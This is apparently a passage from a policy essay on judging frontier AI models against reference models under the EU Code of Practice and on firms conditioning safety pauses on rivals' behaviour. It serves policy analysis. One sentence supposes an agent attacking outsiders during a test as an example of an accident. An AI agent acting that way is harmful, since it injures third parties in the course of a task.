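The new model has to meet conditions too. Its provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm, or know of any difference in its design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must all be equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, because these benchmarks test ability and lower scores are evidence of lower risk.

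A provider that qualifies doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also mentions an exemption from publishing summaries of the safety framework and the model report.

Comparing a new model with a reference model is a sensible way to avoid repeating a long assessment for every minor update. It is also a much better basis for judging risk than a ranking, because in the standard case somebody has already judged the reference model's risks acceptable in absolute terms. A new model that matches the reference can therefore be considered acceptable too. Ranking first among rivals would not exempt a provider from the full assessment.

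The benchmark condition is hard to apply. If a new model is exactly as capable as the reference, its chance of scoring at or below the reference on all of ten independent benchmarks is only about 1 in 1,000. The provider therefore needs a margin of error, but if the margin is generous, a model that is slightly more dangerous on every benchmark can pass. Samwald and colleagues tell providers to allow for measurement error with a wide safety margin, which should favour caution, though they don't give a number.

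The first condition also has a gap, because a model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment. *Use of reference system*, by davidjosearaujo, describes a stricter rule from European railway safety. A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and operate under conditions similar to those of the new system.

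In practice, the gap probably matters less each year. Leading models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so they would not meet the benchmark condition. Most models that could still use an old reference are small.

The code might allow the kind of slippage that occurs with drugs, because it lets providers disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. Suppose that model B's provider skips external evaluation because B nearly matches model A, and that model C's provider then wants to skip it because C nearly matches B. C's provider can do so only if B has completed "the full systemic risk assessment", as the first condition requires. On a strict reading it hasn't, since part of the assessment was skipped, and C has to be compared with A. On a looser reading, B met every requirement that applied to it and can become the next reference. The AI Office could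 settle the matter by insisting on the strict reading.

If a reference turns out to be unsafe, the code gives the provider six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

Another exemption compares a model with others that are available. Providers don't have to meet the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, according to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025). This is an unofficial website run by Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code. The comparison is reasonable here because the commitment is meant to prevent theft and unauthorised release, and a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. Meeting the exemption's condition doesn't show that either model is safe to release.

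### Pausing only if rivals do

A company can also base how careful it is on what its rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar promises, and that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

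The argument for such conditions is that a company that pauses alone may not make the world any safer. Customers and researchers would move to less careful developers, and the company would lose influence over the industry and access to the most advanced models for its safety research.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company's models have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless rival's have a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3%. Pausing makes things worse only if it raises the rival's risk above 4%, for example because the rival grows quickly and cuts corners. That could happen, but the people who predict it usually work for the company that would lose money by pausing.

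The argument is most convincing for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that will help with a cyberattack, withdrawing an equally capable one may not prevent many attacks. The argument is weaker for accidents, such as an agent attacking outsiders during a test, because a second company running such agents adds its own accidents to the first company's.

The institute's reviewers reply that these conditions encourage "a collective race to the bottom". If three developers have equally advanced systems, none has a significant lead, so a policy like Anthropic's would not make any of them pause even if all three systems were dangerous. Companies can also lower each other's standards gradually. If two rivals take turns cutting their safety spending to 90% of the other's, each could say throughout that it was nearly matching the industry standard, but after ten cuts spending would be about 35%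 of its original level.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the index's reviewers, says in the web edition that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so" (Future of Life Institute).

Conditional promises can still be useful. If every company promises to stop once the others do, and each can check that the others have stopped, none of them loses by keeping its promise. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have said they support such a pause. But the proposals don't specify what would start or end the pause, or who would decide, and no company has offered to go first. Until somebody settles those points, every company can keep its promise without pausing.

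A company that thinks it has to keep up with its rivals could at least report first whether its safeguards meet a level it set in advance, and then say whether it intends to go ahead anyway because of competition. If the company failed its own test, the public would know. A standard that moves with the competition can hide that failure.

### What to compare with

A comparison can show that a system is good enough only if someone has established, independently of the competing systems, that the baseline is adequate. For the clinic at night, the baseline is the harm of leaving the patient untreated. For a new version of a model, it can be an older version that has passed a full assessment for the same use.

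The margin also has to keep failures within an absolute limit, and the company has to measure it from the same reference model each time. Suppose a company can accept failures in at most 1% of tasks and has a reference model that fails in 0.4%. It could let new models fail up to 0.5 percentage points more often than that reference, so none would fail in more than 0.9% of tasks. If it replaced the reference with each new model, the second successor could fail in 1.4% of tasks.

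The limit depends on how people use the system. If the company starts handling ten times as many tasks but can't accept more failures in total, its limit falls from 1% to 0.1%. The old reference, which fails on 0.4% of tasks, is then no longer good enough, and neither is a new model that matches it.
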